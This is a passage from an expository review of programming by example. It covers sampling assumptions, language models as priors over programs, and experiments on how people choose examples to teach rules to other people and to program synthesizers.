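In the four-cell game, "cell 1 filled" and "cell 2 filled" leave four segments, which the learner considered equally plausible at the start.

| Segment | Filled cells | Weak sampling | Strong sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
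| 1–2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 0–2 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 1–3 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0–3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The strong-sampling column comes from the weights 1/4, 1/9, 1/9 and 1/16, divided by their sum. Two random draws would have a one-in-four chance of both landing on the middle cells if the whole row were filled, but would be certain to land there if the segment were 1–2. After four draws that all land on cells 1 and 2, the probability of segment 1–2 rises to 0.69, and after six it reaches 0.84. Under weak sampling, it stays at 0.25 however many times the learner sees those two cells.

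Tenenbaum tested whether people reason this way. He showed six people dots on a screen, told them the dots were randomly chosen examples of healthy insulin and cholesterol levels, and asked them to draw the rectangle that contained all healthy levels. Over 216 trials, he varied the number of dots from 2 to 50 and how widely they were spread. People drew rectangles somewhat larger than the area the dots covered. They left a smaller margin when there were more dots and a larger one when the dots were more spread out. Weak sampling predicts the same margin every time, and always choosing the smallest rectangle that contains the dots predicts no margin. Strong sampling, with a prior about how large such rectangles usually are, fitted the averages closely.

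Tenenbaum tested only six people, and he told them that the dots came from the rectangle at random. So the experiment shows that people can use this information, but not that they assume strong sampling when nobody mentions it. Fernbach's *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (2006) found that people followed the size principle more often, though still inconsistently, when the task made strong sampling explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified.

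Weak sampling usually describes spreadsheets better. The names were in the column before the user thought of a rule, and she often fills in only the top row. A program that returns initials also gives an output for every name, so she has no narrower set of positive names to draw from. Strong sampling fits better when the user highlights the telephone numbers in a document, because each highlight is a case that satisfies the rule. Wrongly assuming strong sampling can make a learner too confident. If the teacher showed cells 1 and 2 only because someone asked about them, the examples don't justify raising the probability of segment 1–2 from 0.25 to 0.47.

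Neither assumption describes a teacher who picks examples, such as the two ends of the segment, to help the learner. A learner that expects such a teacher can infer more from the same two cells.

### Language models as the source of the prior

Language models are trained on a great deal of code that people wrote for real purposes, so the programs they generate tend to be ones a person might want. This makes them a natural source for the prior. In *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, Li and Ellis (2024) gave a model the examples, had it generate many Python programs, ran each program on the examples, discarded those that failed, and returned one of the rest at random.

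Language models of the time were poor at inferring programs from examples without extra training. So Li and Ellis started from a small set of problems, had a language model write many similar programs and inputs, and ran the programs to get the outputs. They then trained a model to infer each program from its inputs and outputs. Their largest model, with 33 billion parameters, solved 82% of a difficult set of text-editing tasks, while FlashFill in Excel solved 33%.

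The model generated at least one correct program for 88% of the tasks, and the system returned a correct one for 82%. In the other 6% of tasks, the system returned a wrong program that also fitted the examples. Ambiguity therefore explains about a third of the failures. In the rest, the model never generated a correct program.

Li and Ellis also give a task that shows what a language model adds. The examples map "NY" to "New York", "CA" to "California" and "AK" to "Alaska", and the model's program contains a list of states. The text of "NY" doesn't determine the output for "TX", so a learner has to know what the abbreviations stand for. A small language of text operations doesn't include that knowledge.

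The model almost never wrote a correct program on its first attempt. It needed tens or hundreds of attempts, and running the programs on the examples removed those that failed. Its success also depended on training on similar tasks. A smaller model solved 76% of the text-editing tasks after training on problems from the same collection, but only 59% after training on an easier collection. A prior learned from one group of users may therefore suit another group less well.

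In *PBE Meets LLM*, Zhang and Park (2025) tested general-purpose models without extra training. Each task showed how one table becomes another, and the model had to write a program that would do the same to a new table. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 79.7% with a single attempt. Two older search-based systems, Foofah and PROSE, scored 57.1% and 47.3%. The best result, 86.3%, came from running Foofah first and using GPT-4o when Foofah failed. The scores include credit for partly correct tables, so they are not the share of tasks solved. Models have improved greatly since, so these results and Li and Ellis's are mainly of historical interest.

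Zhang and Park's examples of failure are less dated. They name ambiguity as one of the two most common and damaging causes, with a failure rate of 87% on the cases they classify as ambiguous. In one task, four rows for the same item become a single row with the item's code followed by four amounts. The second column of the example happens to contain 1, 2, 3 and 4. GPT-4o's program used those numbers as the positions of the amounts, which reproduced the example. The program crashed on the test table, where that column contained 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9.

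Zhang and Park think this pattern misled the model, since the intended program ignores the column. But a person might hesitate too, because if the numbers were months, it would be reasonable to use them as positions and leave gaps for the missing ones.

In another of their failures, the example mostly resolved the apparent ambiguity. The task was to extract the year an author died, and GPT-4o's program turned "2-Dec-65" into 2065. The example turned "6-Nov-62" into 1962 and "21-May-00" into 2000, and any program that fits both with a single cut-off between the centuries would give 1965. Common sense should also have ruled out a death in the future. A better prior, or simply a check against the example, could fix this kind of mistake.

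Language models can also infer a rule from examples in a prompt and apply it directly, without writing a program. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of models doing this with prompts that contained two ambiguous examples for every unambiguous one. An ambiguous example fits two rules. For instance, "Paris → Paris" fits both "copy the word" and "capitalise the word", while "dog → Dog" fits only the second.

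Wang and colleagues measured *attention*, the weight a model gives to each part of the prompt as it computes an answer. Most of their main results come from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The parts of the network that assemble its representation of the task gave more weight to unambiguous examples than to ambiguous ones, and the difference grew when the examples could influence one another's representations. The difference disappeared when the researchers replaced the internal signals that attract attention to the ambiguous examples with signals from unambiguous ones.

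This roughly matches the formula for consistent programs. An example that fits both rules leaves their relative probability unchanged, so only the unambiguous examples should affect the choice between them. However, the prompts always included some examples that fit only one rule. If every example fits both, the model has to rely on its prior.

### Odd programs and plausible ones

A prior that resembles human judgement is good at ruling out programs that almost nobody would want. Almost no one who types "Mr Feynman" wants a title that takes a letter from the first name, and almost no one wants a program with a special exception for Ada Lovelace, so a system loses little accuracy by never returning such programs. Much of the success of the learned rankings and the language models comes from cases like these, where people would agree on the answer if they saw the alternatives.

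Ranking can't satisfy every user when people find both programs plausible. Suppose that of 100 users who type the same example into similar spreadsheets, 60 want one program and 40 want another. The best any ranking can do with this information is return the first program, which fails 40 of them. Even a model that matched human judgement perfectly would assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and still have to pick one. More training data would only make the estimate of the split more precise. A language model may also be badly calibrated and put nearly all its probability on one program, which hides the ambiguity from the user.

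Zhang and Park's table of authors contains a case of this kind that their test could not detect. Living authors are marked "Living", and the correct output for them was 2025. A program could produce that output by always printing 2025 or by printing the current year. Both programs gave the same answer on every row in 2025, but their answers would differ a year later, and someone reusing the program then could reasonably want either.

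Greater knowledge can even add plausible programs. Singh and Gulwani point out that a richer programming language handles more tasks but requires more examples from the user. FlashFill's small language could not express "the title that suits this person", which ruled out that reading of "Mr Feynman". A language model can write both that program and one that always prints "Mr". Both turn Stephen Wolfram into "Mr Wolfram", and their outputs first differ at Marie Curie. The user could resolve the ambiguity by filling in Curie's row as her second example, if she realizes that it is different.

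## How people choose examples to teach other people

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compares two sequences that a teacher could use to convey the rule "even numbers" with three examples: 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202. Random draws from a list of even numbers would produce either sequence with the same probability. But no sensible teacher would use the first, because the learner would probably conclude that the rule is "the number 2". Neither weak nor strong sampling describes a teacher who chooses examples this way.

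### A model of helpful teaching

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, proposed a formula for it. A teacher with the rule h in mind chooses the example, or set of examples, d with probability

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)ᵃ

Here P_learner(h | d) is how strongly the learner would believe in h after seeing d, and a controls how strictly the teacher sticks to the best examples. The teacher considers only examples that are true of h.

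Shafto and colleagues work through a small "line game", which amounts to the four-cell game with one cell fewer. It has three cells, numbered 0 to 2, and six possible segments. Each example reveals two cells. The last three columns give the probability that the teacher shows each pair, assuming the teacher wants to convey the full row and the learner treats all consistent segments alike.

| Pair shown | Learner's belief in the full row | a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 5 |
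|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 filled | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0 and 2 filled | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 1 and 2 filled | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

When a is 0, the teacher picks any true pair at random. When a is 1, she shows the two ends twice as often as either other pair, because they would make the learner twice as confident. As a grows further, she shows the two ends almost every time. Shafto and colleagues point out that always choosing the best example is ideal only if the teacher knows exactly which rules the learner considers and how plausible the learner finds them. They set a to 1 in all their predictions.

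The learner can also take the teacher's choice into account:

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

Each formula depends on the other. To solve them, one can start with a teacher who picks true examples at random and work out what the learner would believe. The next step is to work out which examples a teacher who anticipated those beliefs would choose. These two steps are repeated until the numbers stop changing.

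The pair "cell 0 filled, cell 2 empty" fits both segment 0 and segment 0–1, so a learner who thinks the pair is random gives each a probability of 0.5. A teacher with segment 0 in mind has two better options, "cell 0 filled, cell 1 empty" and "cells 1 and 2 empty", which each fit only that segment. With a = 1, she therefore shows the ambiguous pair only 20% of the time. A teacher with segment 0–1 in mind shows it a third of the time, because every true pair also fits one other segment. A learner who knows how the teacher chooses raises the probability of segment 0–1 to 0.63. Another round of the same reasoning gives 0.69, and further rounds bring it closer to 1. Two cells can then convey a segment that would take three cells to identify by elimination.

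Hardly anyone goes through these rounds consciously. Shafto and colleagues intend the formulas to describe which examples people end up choosing, and leave open how people choose them.

### Marking the edge of a rule

For a rule with a sharp edge, the model predicts that teachers will choose examples close to that edge. Shafto and colleagues tested this with rectangles on a board. Eighteen students at the University of Louisville each saw 30 rectangles and, for each one, clicked two points to help a learner find it. The screen marked whether each point was inside or outside the rectangle.

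To compare rectangles of different sizes, the researchers divided each one into a three-by-three grid. After a correction for area, 87% of the inside points were in the four corner squares, compared with 50% expected from random clicks. They also divided the area outside the rectangle into three bands. By a similar measure, 97% of the outside points were in the band nearest the rectangle, compared with a third expected from random clicks.

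Text patterns are closer to what spreadsheet users need. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, asked 39 online workers, most of whom had no programming experience, to teach four patterns to a friend:

- three or more letters "a" and nothing else
- exactly five digits
- anything that ends in "s"
- anything that begins with an opening square bracket and ends with a closing one

The teachers made up their own strings, labelled them as matching or not, and decided how many to give. The sets contained between 1 and 13 strings, with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

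Many of the negative examples were near misses, like the ones Winston used to teach "arch". Teachers often made them by slightly editing a positive example, such as changing 12345 to 1234. Two examples that differ slightly but have opposite labels are called a *minimal pair*. To measure how common this was, Ouyang and Frank clustered the strings within each set, grouping strings that were at most about two single-character edits apart. They found an average of 3.27 clusters per set, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Clusters usually began with a positive example (102, versus 28 that began with a negative one), and teachers tended to finish one cluster before starting the next.

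The rectangle teachers put their outside points close to the edge but not close to their inside points, so they didn't create minimal pairs. Minimal pairs are probably more useful for text, because two arbitrary strings differ in so many ways that the learner can't tell which difference changed the label.

Even so, a minimal pair tests only the feature the teacher edits. One worker gave "[dog]" and "[cat]" as positive examples of the bracket rule and "dog" and "cat" as negative ones. These examples are very clear, but they also fit the rule "begins with an opening bracket", since each negative example lacks both brackets. Another worker's negative examples included "ksuen]" and "[skfhme5". Each has one bracket, so together they show that a match needs both.

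The teachers also mislabeled an average of 6.6% of their examples. In one set for the five-digit rule, a teacher labeled 32140 as not matching and 32146 as matching. A learner who trusted both labels would look for a rule that separates a final 0 from a final 6. Ouyang and Frank suggest that a wrong label may do more harm when the learner believes the teacher chose every example carefully.

People can be bad at finding the exact boundary. Stanciu (2022), in *The Feasibility of Human Teaching by Sampling*, adapted an experiment in which people taught a robot so that participants taught another person instead. Each of the 24 participants put 26 items in order, for instance from quiet to loud, and chose where "loud" began. They then labelled items to teach that boundary. The best set for teaching any threshold is the two items closest to it, one on each side.

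With no limit on the number of examples, participants used 3.84 on average, which left about two boundaries possible. When Stanciu told them to use exactly two examples, more than five boundaries remained possible. Only 11 of the 24 participants found the best pair even once, although they repeated the task with several kinds of item. Plain items, such as coloured circles and lines of different lengths, didn't help.

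People did worse on this problem than on the rectangle, even though this one is much simpler. Differences in how the experiments measured success may partly explain this. Each corner square covered a ninth of the rectangle, so a click could count as a corner without being very near the actual corner. Stanciu's measure required the two items next to the boundary. People may know roughly where to point without working out which alternatives remain.

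Sometimes teachers are also right to choose examples away from a category's boundary. Shafto and colleagues discuss a 1997 experiment by Judith Avrahami and others, in which people taught categories of shapes whose sizes and angles were hard to tell apart. Teachers preferred positive examples well inside the category. The model predicts the same preference once it includes errors in perception, because a learner can easily mistake an example near the boundary for one on the other side.

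### Typical cases and extreme ones

Many everyday categories have no sharp boundary, and the learner needs to know what a typical member looks like and how much members vary. In another experiment, Shafto and colleagues gave 28 students at Berkeley a set of 27 cards, each showing a line between 8 and 22 millimetres long. Most of the lines were close to the average of 14.5 millimetres. The students picked three cards to teach someone what lengths to expect.

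Three cards drawn at random would most likely all show lines of medium length. Nearly half of the students instead chose one short, one medium and one long line, the choice the model predicts to be most likely. Stanciu repeated the task with 20 people in Hungary, and about half made the same choice. When the parameter a is 1, the model doesn't predict that everybody will choose the best type of set, so about half is a good fit. Still, many people chose sets that gave less information about the range.

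In *What Makes a Good Example?* (Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette, 2026), the examples people chose depended on how many they could give. In the study, 24 adults saw families of imaginary creatures that gradually change from one form into another, and chose one, two or three creatures to teach someone the species. When they could choose only one, they most often chose the middle creature, but only 26% of the time, and they chose each of the two extremes 12.5% of the time. With two, they most often chose both extremes, and with three, both extremes and the middle.

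Qiu and colleagues compared these choices with several selection rules, using image-recognition networks to measure how similar the creatures were. Picking the most typical creatures one by one matched people's choices poorly, because it gives three creatures from around the middle. Picking creatures that are as different as possible from each other matched them better. But this rule gives little reason to put a third creature in the middle, because the distances from a point on a straight line to its two ends add up to the same total wherever the point is.

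The rule that matched best, either alone or combined with a preference for difference, was to choose a set that represents the whole family, so that every creature is close to at least one of the chosen ones. These rules don't involve a learner, yet they can produce much the same choices as the Bayesian model, so such choices are weak evidence that a teacher is reasoning about someone else's beliefs. Qiu and colleagues didn't test whether anyone learned better from the popular sets.

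### How learners read chosen examples

Carefully chosen examples help a learner more if the learner knows that the teacher chose them with care. Ouyang and Frank describe the rectangle experiment as showing that learners performed better when they knew someone had chosen the points to help them. But the experiment measured how learners interpreted the points, not how often they found a correct rectangle.

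The researchers told 44 learners that a teacher had chosen the two points on the board, though the points actually came from preset patterns. Another 29 learners picked two points themselves and then found out whether each was inside a hidden rectangle. Everyone then drew where they thought the rectangle was. When both points were inside, the first group tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners, and the second group didn't. The first group also drew the edge close to points that were outside. This is the right way to interpret a helpful teacher's examples, but the groups differed in who picked the points as well as in what they believed about them.

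The experiment with lines avoids this problem. Shafto and colleagues showed each of 84 people a set of three cards. Teachers in the earlier task had chosen some of the sets, and the others were random. Regardless of the set's actual source, the researchers told half the people that a teacher had chosen the cards and the other half that the cards were random. Each person then rated how likely each of nine new lines was to belong to the category.

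People who believed that a teacher had chosen the cards accepted a narrower range of lengths, whether the cards were actually chosen by a teacher or at random. That makes sense, because a teacher would include a long line to show how long the lines get, whereas the longest of three random lines is unlikely to be near the limit. But the belief can also mislead, since the people who accepted the narrowest range were those who saw random cards and thought a teacher had chosen them.

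Their last experiment, on cause and effect, used sets of three switches. A might turn on both B and C (a *common cause*), A might turn on B, which then turns on C (a *chain*), or A and B might each turn on C (a *common effect*). The links sometimes failed. Thirty students chose two switches to turn on, one after the other, to show a learner how the three were connected. They could choose the same switch twice. For each arrangement, the model's predictions for the six possible pairs closely matched the students' choices, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.97.

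Suppose a teacher turns on A twice, and all three switches come on both times. The common cause and the chain explain this equally well. But a helpful teacher would have taught the chain by turning on A and then B, because in the chain B turns on C without turning on A. The learner should therefore lean towards the common cause. Learners who believed they had a teacher did lean that way, while those who thought they were watching someone explore the switches showed no significant preference in this case.

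The effect depended on whether learners had experience of teaching. When a link failed in a surprising way, only learners who had been teachers drew the conclusions that the model predicts. Across the experiment's four tests, they showed all four predicted effects, while learners who had never taught showed two. In the rectangle task, learners who had taught showed all three predicted effects and the others showed two. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught remember which examples they used for which rule and don't have to work it out again as learners. If so, many learners will miss part of what a careful teacher is telling them.

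Ouyang and Frank tested their teachers' text examples by showing each set to ten people, who had to guess the pattern. Success varied between the four patterns and between sets. Ouyang and Frank plotted the results for each set but didn't give an overall success rate. Some teachers had given only one example, such as "aaa" for the first pattern. The wrong guesses were often sensible. For the five-digit pattern, some learners thought that the digits had to increase, which is true of 12345, and for the first pattern some thought that any repeated letter would do. Ouyang and Frank conclude that people can convey a complex rule with a handful of well-chosen examples, even without being paid to choose well.

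### Examples that are easy to take apart

In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 151 people taught patterns of beads. Each of 18 imaginary villages liked three patterns, called motifs, of two or three beads in two colours. The teacher made one ten-bead necklace that contained all three, and the learner had to work out the motifs from it. There are 1,024 possible necklaces and 220 possible sets of three motifs.

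Suppose the motifs are 000, 11 and 001. Both of these necklaces contain them, and the parentheses show where:

| Necklace | Intended motifs | Other motifs it contains | Wrong sets of three that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000000111 | (000)00(001)(11) | 00, 01, 011, 111 | 13 |
| 0001100011 | 0(001)1(000)(11) | 00, 01, 10, 011, 100, 110 | 46 |

The last column gives the counts that Ham and colleagues report. If no two motifs may share a bead, the counts are 8 and 45, which gives much the same comparison. The second necklace changes colour more often, so it contains more kinds of short pattern, and the learner could draw more wrong conclusions from it. For instance, it could come from a village that likes 00, 100 and 11. A teacher following the Bayesian model will usually prefer the first necklace, so they will tend to make simple necklaces even without any special preference for simplicity.

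The 151 teachers made simpler necklaces than random choice would produce, and the model predicted their choices better than random choice did. Their necklaces were even simpler than the model's. For the motifs 00, 100 and 101, people tended to make 0010010100, while the model favoured 1000000101. The people's necklace shows the three motifs one after another in that order from the left, and the last two beads are filler. The model does not account for the order in which a person would read the beads.

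Ham and colleagues then showed necklaces to 295 learners without saying where they came from. Each learner saw six by human teachers, six by the model and six random ones that contained the right motifs. Learners identified the most motifs from the human necklaces, fewer from the model's and fewest from the random ones. Learners also made new necklaces for the village, and only the human examples helped them clearly more than the random ones did.

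So the model's examples were not the best ones for people, although the model chose them to maximise a learner's belief in the right answer. The learner in the formula considers all 220 sets of motifs and is equally good at seeing each of them in the necklace. Real learners probably start at the left and look for natural breaks. When Ham and colleagues added a preference for motifs in order from the left, the combined model predicted the teachers' choices better than either the original model or the preference alone. A general preference for simplicity didn't close the gap between the model's predictions and the teachers' choices. These results are evidence about what teachers expect of learners. They make it plausible that a shared reading habit also explains the better learning, but the experiment didn't test that separately.

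Learners identified only about one motif in three on average, and in 30% of cases they named motifs that weren't consistent with the necklace they saw. Much of the difficulty came from the task, since one example wasn't enough to identify the motifs, even when a good teacher chose it. An ideal learner who considered every possibility, but assumed that the necklaces were random, would have identified only about 1.2 of the three motifs.

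### Showing and doing

A person can also teach by performing a task while someone watches. Ho and colleagues applied the same formula to this case, treating a path through a grid as the example and the person's goal as the rule.

In their first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others earned one if a partner who watched them could work out which goal it was. One goal was up and to the right, and people could reach it equally quickly by going up first or right first. Going right first also looked like heading for another goal, so going up first was clearer. For each of the two goals where the route mattered, people whose bonus depended on a partner took the clearer route 1.82 times out of three on average, compared with 1.05 times for the others.

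The second experiment made showing more useful. White tiles were always safe, but each of three colours could be safe or cost points. Someone who knows which colours are safe and only wants to reach the end takes an efficient route, which may reveal nothing about the colours it doesn't cross. People who were showing made detours over safe colours and went back and forth between them. On average, they returned to previously visited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people who were doing the task. This didn't significantly change the points they won, and a standard learning algorithm inferred the rewards better from their paths.

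The Bayesian model fitted the showing group better, and ordinary efficient planning fitted the doing group better. But in the first experiment, the showing group changed direction more often than the doing group on the way to the third goal, where the Bayesian model predicted no difference. Ho and colleagues think the showing group may have been trying to make it look as if they were heading straight for the goal.

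An Excel user who types a result into the top row is often doing her task more than showing the synthesizer how to do it. She needs that result anyway, and she starts there because it is the first empty cell. If she instead skips down to a name that begins with a lowercase letter and fills in that row, she is choosing an example to teach the synthesizer.

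## Whether people's examples are enough for a machine

People can often teach each other a rule with a few well-chosen examples. A synthesizer may be harder to teach, because it also considers programs that would never occur to a person. Still, developers have long assumed that users' examples are good enough. Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?* and knew of no earlier test.

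### Six functions on lists

Thirty-nine people took part, 25 with a background in computer science and 14 without. Each person read one-sentence descriptions of six functions, such as returning the last item of a list, and typed in examples to teach each function to a computer. They could give up to ten examples per function but were told to give as few as they thought necessary, with the most informative first. Participants never saw what a synthesizer learned from their examples.

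Five synthesizers then learned from each set separately. Popper, Metagol and Aleph search for logic programs built from basic operations, such as taking the first item of a list. HL imitates how people learn list functions. The fifth was the small, 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a language model from 2024. The researchers tested every program on 2,000 new cases, where the default score was 50%, and kept the best result from the five synthesizers.

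For comparison, a postgraduate researcher in program synthesis also wrote a set of examples for each function. This expert knew which synthesizers would learn from them and how those synthesizers worked.

| Function | No computing background | Computing background | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the last item | 89% | 93% | 100% |
| Count the items | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Add a number to the end | 95% | 95% | 100% |
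| Return the largest item | 96% | 79% | 100% |
| Remove the first k items | 92% | 66% | 100% |
| Say whether the list is in ascending order | 85% | 74% | 100% |

Most sets of examples led either to a perfect program or to a score of 50%, so an average of 96% falls short of 100% mostly because a few sets failed completely. In the group without a computing background, the average and spread for the largest item match 13 successes and one failure. For the last item, they fit 11 successes and three failures.

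Ascending order was harder. None of the 14 people without a computing background taught it perfectly, although seven of them reached at least 90%. Of the 25 people with a computing background, three taught it perfectly. So nobody in the first group taught all six functions perfectly, and at most three people in the second group did.

Hocquette and colleagues conclude that people's examples are "typically insufficient". That fits the results for ascending order, but it is too strong for counting items or finding the largest one, which nearly everyone without a computing background taught successfully. A background in computer science didn't help. The group without one had a higher average on four functions and a lower average on one, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

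### Comparison with random lists

The researchers also trained the synthesizers on random examples of two kinds. In one kind, the lists could have any length from 0 to 100. In the other, their lengths were distributed like those of the participants' own lists. For each group of participants, they compared results after two examples, three examples and all ten, which makes six tests. Three of the tests found a significant difference:

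- After two examples, the group without a computing background did worse than random lists of any length.
- After two examples, the group with a computing background did worse than both kinds of random list.
- After ten examples, the group with a computing background did worse than random lists of human-like length.

Random examples had the clearest advantage when the synthesizer was given only two. Random lists with no length limit aren't a practical alternative for users, since they contain 50 numbers on average. Random lists of human-like length never significantly beat the examples from the group without a computing background. At ten examples, the random sets may also have been larger, because people often stopped earlier. For the largest item, for instance, they gave between six and seven examples. The paper's statement that random examples lead to "substantially better performance"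 is true of some of these comparisons but not of most.

### How the examples failed

One participant taught "return the last item" with two four-item lists. A synthesizer learned to return the fourth item, which is correct for both lists. It selected this program because it was simpler to express, with only a few steps and no recursion.

The expert used a list of six items. "Return the sixth item" takes more steps than the recursive program, so a synthesizer that prefers simple programs found the right one. A participant could not have known that six items would work where four did not. But she could have avoided the problem by giving two lists of different lengths, which requires no knowledge of the synthesizer.

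Another participant gave these examples for ascending order:

- 1, 3, 6, 9, 14, 18 → true
- 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 → true
- 0, 1 → true
- 3, 1, 12, 2, 7 → false

A synthesizer produced a program that counts a list as ascending if its first item is less than 2. A third participant gave 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 as examples for "true", and 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 for "false". From these, a synthesizer produced a program that checks only whether the second item is at least as large as the first. Adding 1, 5, 2 as an example for "false" would have ruled out both wrong programs. This list is a near miss, because swapping its last two numbers puts it in order.

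Hocquette and colleagues examine several possible causes, including errors in the examples. In 11 sets, every example had the same mistake, usually because the participant was teaching a different function. For "remove the first k items", one person returned the first k items instead. Four other sets contained a single wrong answer, such as 59 as the largest item of a list that contained 68. When the researchers removed all the faulty examples, the average for "remove the first k items" rose from 92% to 99% in the group without a computing background, but only from 66% to 69% in the other group. Most of the other averages hardly changed, so errors explain only a small part of the failures.

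The number of examples doesn't explain them either, because participants gave more examples than the expert did for every function. For the function that finds a list's largest item, the expert gave three examples, less than half the participants' average. But the expert's lists had 0, 12 and 14 items, while at least three-quarters of the participants' lists had fewer than seven. Here the total length of the examples, a measure proposed by Telle and colleagues, is more informative than their number.

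Longer lists help because they make coincidences rarer. If someone writes two lists of five different numbers in random order, the largest number has a one-in-five chance of being in the same position in both. If it is, the examples also fit a program that always returns the item in that position. For lists of 12 and 14 numbers, the chance is one in 14.

Small numbers also cause coincidences. In the examples for ascending order, three-quarters of the numbers from participants with a computing background were below 9. People tend to begin an ascending list with 0 or 1, so the rule "the first item is less than 2" also fit. Half of the expert's numbers were between 8 and 43, and one of the expert's ascending lists began with 22.

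### The examples or the prior

The expert's examples don't identify the target programs either. Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2024) list the examples in full in an earlier version of the paper, and it is easy to find other programs that fit them.

| Target program | The expert's examples | Another consistent program |
|---|---|---|
| Return the last item | 72, 88, 23, 92, 63, 100 → 100; empty list → none | Return the largest item |
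| Count the items | 72, 88, 23, 2 → 4 | Always return 4 |
| Return the largest item | A list of 14 items → 100; a list of 12 items → 98; empty list → none | Return the fifth item from the end |
| Remove the first k items | Nine items with k = 6 → the last three; three items with k = 0 → all three | Return the last three items |

None of these example sets is a teaching set in the strict sense. They worked because at least one synthesizer ranked the target program above the alternatives. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did not always do so. Given the expert's two examples for returning the last item, it wrote a Python program that returned the largest item and a Prolog program that looked for the number 100. Another synthesizer learned the right program from the same examples.

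Whether a set of examples is sufficient therefore depends on the learner. Chan and Cotterell prove a precise version of this for their synthesizer, which collects examples until one program has more than half of the probability. It treats programs that agree on all its test inputs as one program. If the target starts with at most half of the probability, the synthesizer returns a wrong program exactly when some program with a higher prior than the target is consistent with every example it collected. So the teacher only has to rule out the programs that the learner ranks above the target, as with Telle and colleagues' learner.

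By this standard, the two lists of four items are enough for a learner that prefers "last item" to "fourth item", as most people probably do, but not for one with the opposite preference. Hardly anyone who saw the three ascending lists would conclude that the first item must be less than 2. The failures that the paper describes in most detail seem to come more from the synthesizers' priors than from the participants' teaching. The exceptions are the sets that taught a different function, which no sensible prior would help with.

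Asking people to guess the function from the same examples could separate the two explanations, but the study included no human learners. If people succeeded where the synthesizers failed, the prior would be the cause of the failures. Some evidence suggests that changing the learner helps. Vaduguru and Fried (2024) trained models to infer text patterns from informatively chosen examples, and these models outperformed ones trained without such examples by 23 percentage points.

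Current language models would probably do better than the five synthesizers in the study, but nobody seems to have published a rerun with them. The nearest recent evidence is *DatalogBench* (2026), which tests how well models write programs in Datalog, a logic language for querying data. Given a request in words, six models from 2026 wrote a correct program a little over half the time. Adding one input-output example raised the average by about six percentage points, and the best result was 75.7%. Older synthesizers, which learned from examples alone, reached at most 36%. Because the language models also had the request in words, the comparison doesn't show how well they would learn from examples alone. A better model also doesn't necessarily have a good prior over programs. Chan and Cotterell found that language models assigned the wrong probabilities to programs, which limited the accuracy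 of their method.

The study also made success harder than it would be in practice. An Excel user sees a preview of the results and can add an example if they are wrong, but these participants got no feedback and were asked to give few examples. Hocquette and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to settings without interaction. Unlike the participants, the expert knew the synthesizers, and one person's success shows only that sufficient examples exist. Hocquette and colleagues wrote in the 2024 version of the abstract that "non-experts" typically give insufficient examples, which describes the evidence better than their later wording about humans in general.

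A set of examples passed if any of the five synthesizers learned the function. This made success easier than it would be for a real user, who has one synthesizer and can't pick the best of five afterwards.

### Starting with the clearest cases

The participant who taught ascending order with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 chose two extreme cases. People also favoured extreme cases in *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), an earlier study in which Khan, Zhu and Mutlu asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photographs of objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and labelled each one "graspable" or "not graspable". They then held up photographs for the robot and told it the labels, using as few photographs as they felt necessary.

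If the robot knew that the answer depended only on an object's position along the ruler, two photographs would be enough, one on each side of the boundary. Participants showed about eight on average, and nobody began at the boundary. Twenty people began with the most graspable object and six with the least graspable. Fourteen began with clear examples of both kinds and then generally worked towards the boundary. Another 14 mostly moved along the ruler in one direction. The remaining three, all from the group that could explain its choices in ordinary language, showed only graspable objects. Khan and colleagues suggest that these three felt they had already described the rule.

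Most participants said they wanted to begin with clear examples. Khan and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why this can be sensible. A toothbrush and a building differ in size, colour and many other ways, and the learner doesn't know which difference determines whether an object is graspable. Suppose each object has ten features with values between 0 and 1, and is graspable if the first feature is above 0.5. The learner sees one positive and one negative example, then picks at random among all the single-feature thresholds that separate them.

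If the two objects are right next to the boundary, almost no thresholds on the first feature separate them, so the learner nearly always picks an irrelevant feature and its answers are wrong half the time. If the objects are at opposite ends of the first feature, every threshold on that feature separates them, compared with an average of one-third of the thresholds on each of the nine irrelevant features. The learner then picks the right feature about one time in four, and its expected error falls to 44%. With no irrelevant features, the boundary pair is better, leaving almost no expected error compared with 25% for the extreme pair.

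Further examples rule out most of the irrelevant features, so the teacher should gradually choose pairs that are closer together on the relevant feature. With ten features, the best first pair has values of about 0.94 and 0.06 on that feature, the second about 0.82 and 0.18, and the third about 0.70 and 0.30. Many participants did roughly this.

If this explanation is right, people should begin at the boundary when the items have no irrelevant features. Stanciu's later experiment counts somewhat against this, since people who taught with plain circles and lines were no better at finding the boundary pair. Perhaps people start with clear cases out of habit, whether or not the learner has other features to consider. Either way, starting with clear cases suits a learner that still has to work out what the rule is about. It is less suitable for a synthesizer that must distinguish a fully sorted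 list from one that is sorted only at the start.

### Telling people how to teach

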